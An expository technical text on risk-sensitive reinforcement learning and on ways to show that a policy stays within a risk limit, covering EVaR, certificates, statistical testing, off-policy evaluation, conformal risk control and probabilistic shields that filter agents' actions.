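Operators who want to limit the worst outcomes rarely have a value of γ in mind. EVaR connects such a limit to γ, because it comes from entropic risk at the most favourable γ. A planner can solve the entropic problem for many values of γ and keep the policy with the best EVaR. Unlike in the faulty CVaR method, γ and the policy are both chosen by maximising, so the order does not matter. Since EVaR is never more optimistic than CVaR, a policy that meets a limit on EVaR also meets the same limit on CVaR.

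This safety margin can rule out plans that meet the CVaR limit. In the coin example, declining has a CVaR of −13.33 at the 75% level, which meets a limit of −14, but no plan would meet that limit under EVaR because the best EVaR is −17.05. EVaR is not time-consistent either. Accepting the gamble has the better EVaR before the toss (−17.05 against −17.19), but declining has the better EVaR if the agent calculates again after heads (0 against −2.04). The agent therefore has to keep the γ chosen at the start. Mirzanejad and colleagues list two planning methods from 2025 that build on entropic risk in this way, one by Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément and the other in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*.

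### ERQDP and its reported gaps

Mirzanejad and colleagues' algorithm, ERQDP (2026), handles CVaR and other distortion measures of the total return. It outputs a policy and a gap meant to show how far that policy could be from the best one.

The algorithm describes the possible returns from each state by K numbers: the average of the best 1/K of outcomes, the average of the next 1/K, and so on. Working backwards, it combines these numbers for each action, sorts them, regroups them into K averages and picks the action with the best score. It then calculates the full distribution of returns under the resulting policy, rounding rewards to multiples of 1/c. Over H steps, this rounding changes the risk value by at most H/(2c). Next, it tries changing one decision at a time and keeps any change that improves the value at the start. It repeats the whole process with a larger K until the gap is small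 enough or K reaches a preset maximum.

The gap is the difference between the value of the best policy found and an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. The upper bound comes from the backward pass, which Mirzanejad and colleagues claim finds the best policy for the simplified problem, but it does not in the coin example. With K = 4 the slices represent the 75% level exactly, but the algorithm scores the choice after heads with the same weights as the whole run. It then accepts the gamble and computes an upper bound of about −14.67, which is below the −13.33 that declining achieves. Trying single changes would lead the algorithm to decline, but the bound would still be wrong.

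One of the paper's tests shows the same failure. An agent starts with 5 and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. A bet of b wins b with probability 0.7, wins 10b with probability 0.05, and otherwise loses b. The cost is 100 minus the agent's final wealth. When the goal is the lowest average cost in the worst 20% of runs, ERQDP never bets, so its cost is always 95. Its reported gap is about 10⁻¹⁴.

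A single bet loses 25% of the time, so the worst 20% of cases are all losses. Changing one decision therefore cannot improve on never betting. But an agent that bet 1 in every round would usually make up its losses, and its average cost in the worst 20% of runs would be about 93.3. Mirzanejad and colleagues report a cost of 91.79 for an earlier method by Rigter and colleagues. That comparison is less certain because the two groups' results also differ when the agent only maximises its average, which suggests their versions of the game differed.

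The algorithm did better on a ten-period stock-ordering problem, where its average cost in the worst 2% of runs was 373.26, compared with 386.49 for the best earlier method. On four small grids, its returns in the worst 10% of runs were higher than those of a 2025 method by Ávila Pires and colleagues, by a median of 7.16 points. In the worst 5% of runs, its returns were 4.42 points lower, although the median reported gap was only 0.02.

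Mirzanejad and colleagues say that the gap is a formal certificate only for the simplified problem and a diagnostic for the original one. Given the coin example, even the claim about the simplified problem seems too strong. However, the calculation of a policy's own returns is sound, and an operator could use it to check whether the policy meets a CVaR limit. The operator should not take a small gap as proof that no better policy exists.

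### Risk aversion in a two-step task

Gagne and Dayan also looked for this kind of caution in people. They used existing data from a psychology experiment, keeping only the 792 participants who had responded on all 200 trials. On each trial, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture led to a particular pair of coloured squares 70% of the time and to the other pair the rest of the time. The participant then chose a square and either won a reward or did not. The chance of a reward from each square drifted over time, so people were less certain about squares they had not tried recently.

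The researchers compared a model in which people maximise average reward with one in which they maximise CVaR at a personal risk level. After a penalty for its extra parameters, the CVaR model fitted slightly better on average, but it was better for only 40.2% of participants. For many of them the improvement was large, and many had an estimated risk level below 20%, which indicates strong risk aversion. In standard models, some of this behaviour had appeared as habit or slow learning. For example, a person who keeps choosing a familiar square after several failures may be avoiding a less familiar one. The estimated levels reflect both risk and ambiguity, since participants did not know the reward probabilities.

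The experiment could not show how people handle consistency, because committing to a plan, nesting and recalculating at a fixed level all predict the same choices in this task. Gagne and Dayan designed a grid on which the three differ, and tested it in simulation. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left loses 2, and falling off the bottom loses 15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At a level of 18%, the committed agent heads right wherever it is, even on the bottom row. The agent that recalculates sets out to the right but turns back after slipping, and the nested agent leaves on the left immediately. The committed agent's policy was computed with Chow and colleagues' method, which Hau and colleagues later showed to be unreliable. That policy should be recomputed before the grid is used to test people.

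## How can a given policy be shown to stay within a risk limit?

Many policies come from sources other than a planner that tracks risk, such as an engineer who tuned the policy by hand or a neural network that learned it from rewards. Operators need evidence that such a policy meets their risk limit before they use it. Getting that evidence is a separate problem from learning a policy safely or correcting it during a run. The evidence can come from a model of the system, from trials of the policy, or from records of a different policy.

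If the model has a manageable number of states, the operators can calculate the risk directly. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) does this for runs that never end. Its model gives 1 point for every step in a permitted state and makes every failure permanent. In the long run, a run that never fails averages 1 point per step and a run that fails averages 0, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of never failing. The paper uses this method to find the safest policy, but it works equally well for checking a given one. The calculation needs a separate number for each state, which is impossible when states vary continuously, as with the angle and speed of a pendulum.

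### Certificates

A certificate gives an upper bound on the risk without an exact calculation. It is a function h that assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions when the agent follows the policy:

h(x) ≥ 0 in every state

h(x) ≥ 1 in every failure state

E[h(next state) | x] ≤ h(x) in every state x that is not a failure state

If such a function exists, the probability of ever failing from a starting state x₀ is at most h(x₀). The third condition makes h a supermartingale, a process whose average next value never exceeds its present value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale starting at h(x₀) ever reaches 1 with probability at most h(x₀). The proof extends the argument behind Lundberg's inequality. If we freeze h in each run when it first reaches 1, its average over all runs still cannot rise above h(x₀), so neither can the fraction of runs in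 which it reaches 1. The second condition ensures that h reaches 1 in every run that fails.

Consider a gambler who wins each one-unit bet with probability 0.6 and starts with 10 units. As with the 60% arm in the survival bandit problem, the probability of ruin is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. The certificate for this figure is h(w) = (2/3)^w, where w is the gambler's wealth. It is never negative, it equals 1 when the money runs out, and

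0.6 × (2/3)^(w+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(w−1) = (0.4 + 0.6) × (2/3)^w = (2/3)^w

so its average never rises. A certificate can be useful even if its bound is not exact. The function (3/4)^w also satisfies the conditions and gives a bound of 5.6%. In return for the looser bound, it tolerates some error in the model. It remains valid as long as the chance of winning is at least 4/7, or about 57.1%, even if that chance changes from bet to bet. The first certificate fails if the chance is even slightly below 60%.

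For runs of limited length, h can be allowed to rise slightly on average. If it rises by at most cₜ on average at step t, the probability of failure is at most h(x₀) plus the sum of cₜ over all steps. For the rover, if h is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, each short leg raises the average by 0.01, so five short legs have a risk of at most 5%. This very simple certificate gives the bound np from earlier.

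### Using neural networks to find certificates

Complicated systems require a search for a suitable function, which control engineers often call a barrier certificate. The older approach is to search among polynomials, and the toolbox *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026) includes this approach for systems with noise. Neural networks can represent a wider range of functions, but it is harder to prove that a network satisfies the conditions everywhere.

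*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) alternates between a learner and a verifier. If the risk limit is one in a million, the learner trains a network V to be at most 1 in the starting states and at least 1,000,000 in the unsafe states. Dividing V by a million gives the h above. V must also fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its target. Since V cannot fall below zero, this shows that the system reaches the target and probably avoids the unsafe states on the way.

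The verifier cannot test infinitely many states, so it divides them into cells. It tests the centre of each cell with a margin for how much V could change within the cell. If the test fails, the verifier either uses smaller cells or gives the learner the states where the conditions fail as training examples. The steeper V is, the smaller the cells have to be, and a function that rises from 1 to 1,000,000 is very steep. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8.

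With this change and a better estimate of steepness, they verified a success probability of 99.9999% on all four of their two-dimensional problems, in under three minutes on average. (The dimension is how many numbers describe the state; a pendulum has two.) Without either improvement, verifying a success probability of only 80% for the pendulum took 12 minutes, and attempts at higher probabilities timed out. They verified 99.9999% on one three-dimensional problem in about eight minutes, but only 99.99% on the other. In a preliminary four-dimensional test, only five of ten attempts succeeded at 99.99%, with 90 minutes allowed for each.

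The learner also adjusts the policy, so the certified policy may differ from the one the operators submitted. If the operators cannot accept changes, they may end up without a certificate and without knowing whether the policy is unsafe or the search missed a certificate that exists.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that change continuously in time. Its method computes the worst possible violation of the conditions in each cell and trains the network to reduce the total. Once the total reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate and needs no further verification. The method handled systems of up to five dimensions. With 100 cells along each dimension, a two-dimensional system has 10,000 cells and a five-dimensional one has 10 billion, so even a method that splits cells only where necessary soon becomes impractical as dimensions are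 added.

Larger systems can be verified if they have no noise, because a certificate then only has to show that no path crosses from the safe side of a boundary to the unsafe side. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) tests systems with up to six dimensions. Success can still depend on chance during training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that an older tool, FOSSIL, found a valid certificate in only 70% of its attempts on one six-dimensional system and 80% on an eight-dimensional one. By comparison, a standard drone model has twelve dimensions, which cover position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity.

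Reinforcement learning may already produce a function close to the certificate needed. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) give an agent a reward of 1 for each step in a desired region. If the agent is certain to reach the region, its expected discounted reward rises on average as it approaches. Subtracting this expected reward from its highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls on average, as a certificate must. So far, the result covers only properties that hold with probability 1, and the experiments used small grids where the values could be calculated exactly. A learned value function would only be approximate, and someone would still have to check that it meets the conditions for a certificate.

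### Counting clean runs

The operators could instead run the policy many times and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A rover with a risk limit of 5% needs 59 runs without a failure, and a system with a limit of one in a million needs about three million, which would take almost six years at one run per minute. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the second system would then need about 4.7 million runs in total.

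The test is also hard to pass for a policy whose risk is just under the limit. The rover's plan with five short legs meets the limit with a risk of 4.9%, but it would get through 59 runs without a crash only about 5% of the time. A policy with a risk of 1% would pass 55% of the time, and one with a risk of 0.1% would pass 94% of the time. To show that the five-leg plan is within the limit, the operators would need a far larger test that allows some crashes.

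They also have to choose the number of runs in advance. If they restart the count after every crash and stop at the first 59 clean runs in a row, almost any policy will pass eventually. Trying many policies and keeping one with a clean record causes a similar problem, because some unsafe policies will pass by chance. The runs must also be independent and resemble the real mission.

### Scenario theory

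The 3/n rule assumes that the policy was fixed before the trials. Scenario theory gives a bound when the designer uses the same data to design a policy and to judge it. The designer collects n independent examples of what might happen, called scenarios, and picks the best decision that would have been acceptable in all of them.

Suppose a town builds a flood wall as high as the highest of 100 recorded annual floods. If the floods are independent and come from the same unchanging distribution, the chance that next year's flood exceeds the wall is at most 3%, with 95% confidence. The same bound would apply if the wall had already existed and none of the 100 floods had exceeded it. The town can use the same records to choose the height and to bound the risk because only the highest flood determines the height, and removing any other record would leave it unchanged.

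A support scenario is one whose removal would change the decision. A convex problem with d numbers to choose has at most d support scenarios. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti showed in 2008 that the bound on the probability of failure is then the same as for a fixed policy that failed d − 1 times in n trials. A design with many adjustable numbers can fit the recorded scenarios closely, so it needs more data to achieve the same bound. For a sequential problem, each scenario should contain the disturbances over a complete run, such as the winds during one flight, because successive gusts are not independent.

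Designs often have to meet several requirements. An electricity network, for instance, has to keep each of its lines below its own capacity. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case, with a separate set of scenarios for each requirement. Adding up the bounds on the risk of breaking each requirement is the obvious way to bound the overall risk, but the sum can become useless when there are many requirements. In an example with 1,000 scenarios per requirement, at most 100 support scenarios in total and a confidence level of 99.999%, the bound is 15.8% for one requirement and exceeds 100% by 50 requirements.

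Adding the bounds allows for the possibility that every risk is at its upper limit at once. Garatti and colleagues rule this out by bounding all the risks v₁, v₂, … together:

(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)(1 − v₃) … ≥ t

In the example, t is 0.842 in the worst case, however many requirements there are. The chance of breaking at least one requirement is at most the sum of their risks. With one requirement, this bound is the 15.8% above. With more, the sum is largest when the risks are all equal, and it never exceeds ln(1/t), which is 17.2%. Going from one requirement to a thousand therefore adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the bound.

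This depends on the number of support scenarios staying at or below 100 as requirements are added, which happens when every requirement constrains the same 100 numbers. Each requirement also needs its own 1,000 scenarios. The scenarios must be independent, and the support scenarios alone must lead to the same decision as the full set. Garatti and colleagues expect that later work can remove this last condition.

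Kong and colleagues also use scenario theory to find certificates for systems too large to divide into cells. They sample states, require the conditions to hold at each one, and conclude with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small region. This worked in at least ten dimensions. Sampling can handle many more dimensions on some problems. *SCORE* (2026) used a different statistical method to find the states from which a linear system with 500 dimensions settles down, although it did not bound a probability of failure. Methods that combined neural networks with exact solvers failed on this task beyond two dimensions.

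Even a small gap in a certificate can undermine its bound on failure, because the gap is measured by its share of sampled states, not by how often the policy visits them. If the policy steers the system into the gap, h may jump from near 0 to 1 there, and the bound no longer follows.

### Records of another policy

Sometimes even a single trial of a policy is too dangerous or expensive, but records from a different policy are available. For example, a hospital may have years of data on its current way of choosing doses and want to evaluate a new one. In 2015, Philip Thomas and co-authors developed a method for this called high-confidence off-policy evaluation.

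The method weights each recorded run by the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would have. The weighted average of the outcomes is a fair estimate of the new policy's average outcome. The method doesn't require knowing how the patient or the terrain responds to an action, because the probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies and cancel. If the outcome is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, the new policy's average outcome is its probability of failure.

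Suppose the rover's old policy tossed a fair coin on each leg, and the operators want to evaluate the plan of five safe legs followed by five short ones. About one run in 1,024 follows the whole plan, and each of those has a weight of 1,024, so an estimate from 10,000 records would depend on about ten runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for an average, depends on the largest value any run can contribute. Here it gives a margin of about 12.5 for a probability that cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 16 billion records. If the two policies differed only on the last leg, no weight would exceed 2, and the margin from 10,000 records would be about 0.024.

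Thomas and his co-authors cap the largest weighted returns to reduce the problem. If returns are never negative, capping cannot raise their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. For a risk limit, the return would be 1 for a run without failure. They tested the method on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 100,000 recorded runs and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound far below zero, while their method gave a useful one.

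Even with capping, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take in the same situation, and the operators must know those chances. A hospital whose doctors never gave frail patients a high dose cannot learn from its records what such a dose would do to them. If the doctors used their own judgement, the hospital also has to estimate how likely each choice was, and may miss something the doctors saw in the patient but did not record.

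### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2022, uses past cases to set an adjustable level of caution. Each case has a loss between 0 and 1, and more caution must never increase the loss. With n past cases and a limit α on the average loss, the method picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss over the n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

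The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss in the next case. With 999 past cases and a limit of 5%, the past losses may total at most 49. The expected loss in the next case is then at most 5%.

The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, so the new case is no more likely to be the worst than any other. In one test, a program marked polyps in images of the bowel, and the loss was the share of each polyp that it missed. Marking more of the image reduces the loss but includes more healthy tissue. The method kept the average share missed at about the level the researchers had chosen.

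The guarantee holds on average over the past cases and the new one, so a user with an unlucky set of past cases may have a higher risk. This is why the method seems to need less data than the 3/n rule. After n cases with no loss, its bound is 1/(n + 1), but it lacks the 3/n rule's 95% confidence. A limit of one in a million still requires at least 999,999 past cases.

An agent's own actions can break exchangeability. Suppose the rover's operators set its tolerance for steep slopes using records from cautious drives. With the new setting, the rover takes routes that the cautious drives avoided, so the slopes it meets differ from those in the records. Steps within a run are not exchangeable either, because each action affects the next state.

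Treating each whole run as one case helps with the second problem but creates others. A recorded drive shows only what happened at the setting in use, whereas researchers can rerun a program on the same image at every setting. More caution may also increase the loss over a whole run, as when a rover takes a long detour and gets caught in a dust storm. The operators could gather new runs at each setting, or weight the old ones as Thomas and his co-authors do, but they would have to rely on those methods' assumptions.

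### Trusting the model, the sampling or the past

A correct model can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose the gambler has 49 units and the limit on the risk of ruin is one in a million. If the chance of winning is always at least 57.1%, the certificate (3/4)^w bounds the risk at about 0.75 in a million. If 1,500 of 2,500 recorded bets were wins, the chance of winning is above 58% with 95% confidence, so the gambler meets the limit. Without the model, showing this with the same confidence would take about three million complete runs with no ruin.

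This method needs less testing because it assumes that every future bet has the same odds as the recorded ones. If the odds get worse when the gambler is nearly broke, a state that rarely appears in the records, the certificate is wrong and the 2,500 bets are unlikely to reveal it. Complete trials do not need this assumption, because a ruined run counts as a failure whatever the cause. However, the trial conditions must be a fair sample of the real ones, and a tester who picks convenient sites or calm days can bias the sample without noticing.

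Using old records avoids the danger of new trials, but the records are most trustworthy when the new policy differs little from the old one and nothing else has changed. For a policy that does something new, the operators need either a model or some trials, and they can begin the trials in a simulator or with small stakes. A certificate with some slack is useful alongside such trials because every step of a run tests the model behind the certificate, while counting clean runs gives only one observation per run.

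## Can a monitor hold another agent to the limit?

When operators cannot verify a policy in advance, for instance because it is a neural network that changes as it learns, they can place a monitor between the agent and its environment. This monitor, which computer scientists call a shield, checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would break the risk limit. A shield needs a model of the environment and a list of failure states, but not the agent's policy or rewards.

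*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. In post-shielding, the agent proposes an action, and the shield either passes it on or substitutes a safe one. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing agent. But if the agent is still learning, its designers have to credit each reward to the action that actually took place, or the agent will learn incorrectly from it.

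### When the limit is zero

Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors introduced the classical shield for reinforcement learning in 2018. Könighofer and colleagues explain it with a drone that flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. When the drone flies north, a southwest wind may also push it one cell east. The designers first mark the cells with buildings as unsafe. They then mark every cell from which, whatever the drone does, the wind could carry it into a marked cell, and repeat this step until there are no new cells to mark. A cell can therefore be unsafe even when a collision is several moves away.

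The shield allows any action that cannot lead to a marked cell. Every unmarked cell has at least one such action, because otherwise the designers would have marked it. A drone that starts in an unmarked cell therefore always has an allowed action and never enters a marked cell.

The shield also interferes as little as possible. It changes only actions that could lead to a marked cell, from which the wind might cause a collision whatever the drone did next. A policy with no chance of a collision never proposes such an action, so the shield never changes that policy's actions.

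A classical shield blocks the short way on every leg, so the rover ends with 10 points. When some risk is unavoidable, the shield allows only actions that do not raise the lowest probability of failure the agent can still achieve.

### Judging each action separately

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to environments where some risk is acceptable. Its shield calculates the lowest probability of failure that the agent could achieve after each action, and blocks the action if this probability is more than a set multiple of the lowest available. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) with a setting of one half, if the safest policy has a 10% risk, the shield allows any action after which the agent can keep the risk to 20%. The rule does not help the rover. The safe way has no risk, and no multiple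 of zero reaches 1%, so the shield still blocks every short leg.

Könighofer and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead. In their example, an agent takes four steps, each a choice between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. The limit for all four steps is 10%, which allows the risky action only once. But at every step the shield checks only whether the agent could still meet the limit by being careful from then on. This is the same renewal error that affected the rover. The check passes every time, so the agent may take the risky action four times, for a total risk of 34.4%.

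Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that shields with a relative threshold fail in the same way. Their first example has three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can accept or decline a 10% risk of failure, and in the last it faces a 10% risk that it cannot avoid. The possible totals are

no optional risk: 10%

one optional risk: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

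both optional risks: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

At each of the first two stages, the risky action leaves an achievable risk of 19%, compared with 10% for the safe action. That is less than double, so a shield with a setting of one half allows the risky action both times. Taking it both times brings the total risk to 27.1%, which exceeds the 10% limit in the paper's introduction and the 20% limit in its worked example. Under the 20% limit, the agent may take the risky action at either stage but not both. Whether the second is acceptable therefore depends on whether the agent took the first, which this shield does not record.

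Könighofer and colleagues know about this problem but still prefer shields without a memory. They argue that rules that count past risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of dangers it has already survived. This description is fair, but a shield that ignores those dangers cannot guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole run.

### Why no shield can do everything

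A shield with a memory can avoid the renewal error, but it cannot always match the classical shield, which both enforces its limit and leaves every safe policy alone. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can do both.

The proof uses an example in which chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or one that always fails. The limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that chooses the failing action on only one side, whether left or right, has a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always fails.

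Suppose a run goes left and the agent proposes the failing action. Blocking it would interfere with a safe policy, the one that takes this action only on the left. A shield that leaves every safe policy alone must therefore allow the action on the left and, by the same reasoning, on the right. But then it also allows the policy that fails on both sides, so it does not enforce the limit.

The same argument applies to a 5% limit if the fork occurs in only one run in ten. Each failing action then adds 5% to the total risk, so either one alone stays within the limit, but the two together add 10%.

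The limit covers all possible runs, but a shield has information about only one. What happens on the left doesn't reveal what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield could read the agent's whole policy, it could calculate the total risk and there would be no dilemma. The theorem applies because a shield has to work with any agent.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that fill in the missing information with an assumption. The optimistic shield's calculation assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch the run did not take. The shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

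incurred risk = Σ P(hₖ) [q(sₖ, dₖ) − v(sₖ)]

Here v(sₖ) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from the state at step k, and q(sₖ, dₖ) is that probability after the agent chooses dₖ. The difference is the avoidable risk that the choice adds. P(hₖ) is the probability that a run reaches this point by this path, so a risk on a rare branch counts for less. The shield allows a choice if the total of these weighted risks does not exceed the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

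For the rover, v is always 0 and each short leg adds 1% times the probability of getting that far. Five short legs bring the total to 4.90%. A sixth would bring it to 5.85%, so the shield blocks it. If the rover does not randomise, this calculation is exact, because all the runs that have not crashed follow the same path.

Now suppose the sky is clear in half of all runs and hazy in the other half, which doesn't affect the driving. Each path is half as likely, so each short leg adds half as much risk. Ten short legs in clear weather add 4.8%, and ten in haze add another 4.8%. The optimistic shield allows both, so the rover crashes in 9.6% of runs.

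The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other branches. It starts from the highest risk the agent could run and tracks how far the agent's choices have reduced it. It allows avoidable risks only once the worst total is within the limit. In the example without weather, the rover must take five safe legs first, after which even five short ones would carry a risk of only 4.9%. The shield would reject a plan of five short legs followed by five safe ones, although it is equally risky. With two kinds of weather, the shield never allows a short leg, because it always assumes the rover would take ten short legs in the other weather.

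Each shield keeps one of the two strong guarantees. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, because the avoidable risk along one path cannot exceed the avoidable risk of the whole policy. However, it ensures only that the choices along each path are consistent with some safe policy, which may be a weak guarantee, as the weather example shows. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit, but it may block a safe policy whenever the choices so far are also consistent with an unsafe one.

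### Saturated shields

A shield can allow more than the pessimistic one and still enforce the limit if it divides the permitted risk between the branches in advance. At the fork, it could allow the failing action only on the left, or only on the right. It could also let the agent choose the failing action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP with an achievable limit, but there are usually many, and none is the most permissive. For a rover that does not randomise, one saturated shield allows up to five short legs in either weather, while another allows all ten in clear weather and none in haze.

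The proof gives no general method for computing a saturated shield, so Heck and colleagues build towards one from records of the agent's behaviour. They start with the classical shield and go through the recorded choices in order. For each choice, they calculate the risk of the worst policy the shield would allow with that choice added, and they permit the choice if that risk is within the limit. The order matters because a few useless risky choices early in the log can use up the allowed risk.

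The shield can also learn while the agent is operating. In that case, it blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may allow it from the next run onwards. This delay is necessary because, at the fork, a shield that updated itself in the middle of a run would approve the failing action on the left in runs that went left, and the failing action on the right in runs that went right. The agent would then fail every time, even though each update would be safe by itself.

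*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works around the missing information by requiring more from the agent. The state includes a safety level, which is the risk the agent may still run. With each action, the agent must also choose a safety level for every possible next state, and these levels must not exceed the current one on average. At the fork, the agent would have to divide its 50% between left and right before knowing which way it would go. The method guarantees that the agent stays within the limit during both training and use, as long as the safety-relevant part of the model is known.

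### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a small corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a battery management problem. Every task had at least one risk-free policy. The table shows results from two of these tasks for an agent trained only for reward. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's proposed choices that the shield left unchanged. The local shield is memoryless and tests the increase in risk by subtraction instead of division.

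| Shield | Large drone task, 20% limit: failures | Allowed | Battery task, 5% limit: failures | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | all | 47.9% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 16.0% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Local | 13.9% | 91.5% | 47.9% | nearly all |
| Optimistic | 58.6% | 96.7% | 16.1% | nearly all |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 16.0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Built from records | 20.0% | 74.3% | 5.0% | 84.8% |
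| Built during use | 19.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% | 83.9% |

The optimistic shield, the pessimistic shield and the shield built during use were tested in simulated runs of 50 steps, which can miss later failures. This probably explains why the optimistic shield appears to reduce failures in the battery task despite blocking almost nothing. In the corridor, an agent that moved at random failed 73.3% of the time without a shield and 73.1% with the optimistic shield set to a 5% limit. The shield made little difference because random choices split the runs into so many unlikely paths that the incurred risk on any one of them stays small.

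In the large drone task, the local shield stayed within the limit and allowed more than any of the safe shields. But in the battery task, it let the agent fail 47.9% of the time when the limit was 1%. An operator would have to test each agent separately to know which kind of result to expect, and avoiding such tests is one reason to use a shield.

The shields built from records enforced the limit and usually allowed many more choices than the classical shield, but they depend on the agent repeating itself. With a random agent in the smaller drone task, a million recorded steps added almost nothing, and the shield allowed 72.2% of choices, the same as the classical one. A memoryless version, which used only the current state, allowed 81.2% there but only 16.0% in the large drone task with the reward-seeking agent.

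Computing time was not an obstacle. The slowest shield made about 700 checks a second on one processor core, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The largest task had 87,000 states, and Könighofer and colleagues report that other shields have handled models with billions.

### Restricting an agent that governs

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, apply a similar idea to an agent that sets taxes and public spending. In their model, people rate each state of society, rather than working from a list of failure states. A formula combines the ratings into a single measure of social welfare. It can be a plain average or give more weight to people who are badly off, but it cannot depend only on the worst-off person, because a sample of assessors might leave that person out. Future welfare is a discounted sum, like the return.

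Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a policy as safe if, in any state, every action it might choose satisfies

E[best achievable future welfare from the next state] ≥ ω

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ω is a chosen minimum. An action fails the test if it is likely to lead to a situation that no later policy could repair.

This is a weak requirement, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge. A good future must remain possible, but the agent does not have to bring it about. A safe policy could keep a society in misery indefinitely, as long as some better policy was always available. The probability δ also applies to each state separately. If δ is 1% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe decision in 100 is up to 63%.

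To restrict an existing policy, such as one based on a language model, the method estimates the value of each action with a world model. It samples possible next states, asks assessors to rate them, and repeats this for several steps ahead. It keeps an action only if the estimate is at least

γω + U + α

where γ is the discount factor, U is the highest possible rating and α is a margin for errors. The reason for this threshold is that an action's value is its immediate welfare plus γ times the best achievable future welfare. Immediate welfare is at most U, so if the total is at least γω + U, the future part must be at least γω. The margin α covers errors in the model, the limited number of samples and assessors, and the limited number of steps.

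The method then sets the probability of every rejected action to zero and scales up the others. If the policy gave three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the last one is rejected, the remaining two become 62.5% and 37.5%. (The paper's formula divides by the rejected share, 20%, but the probabilities add up to 1 only when divided by the remaining share, 80%.) If no action passes, the agent stops acting, which is safe only if a government can do nothing for a while without causing harm.

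A separate theorem concerns a more ambitious aim, a policy whose expected welfare is within ε of the best possible. It requires the divergence between the true probabilities and the world model, measured by relative entropy, to be less than

ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

for every state and action, where ΔU is the range of the ratings. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ΔU = 1, this comes to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. If the true chance of an event is 50%, the model's figure has to be within about 0.0025 percentage points of it. Estimating the chance of heads to that standard error would take about 400 million tosses of a coin, and nobody can try out a tax policy 400 million times. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a better method might need less accuracy. Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves think such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions.

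The safety method has no fixed accuracy requirement, but a poor enough model raises α so high that no action passes. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9 and ω is 5, half the highest possible future welfare. Then, even with unlimited samples and assessors, misjudging a 50% chance by more than about 2.3 percentage points would rule out every action. This is far less demanding than the other theorem's requirement, but still hard for an economic forecast to meet. Measuring the model's error exactly would also require the true probabilities, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a conservative estimate.

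### A correct model and a recognisable failure

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. Suppose a rover's shield uses a crash rate of 1% per short leg, but the ground is sand and the true rate is 4%. The shield allows five short legs and records an incurred risk of 4.9% when the actual risk is 18.5%, and its own calculation would not reveal the error.

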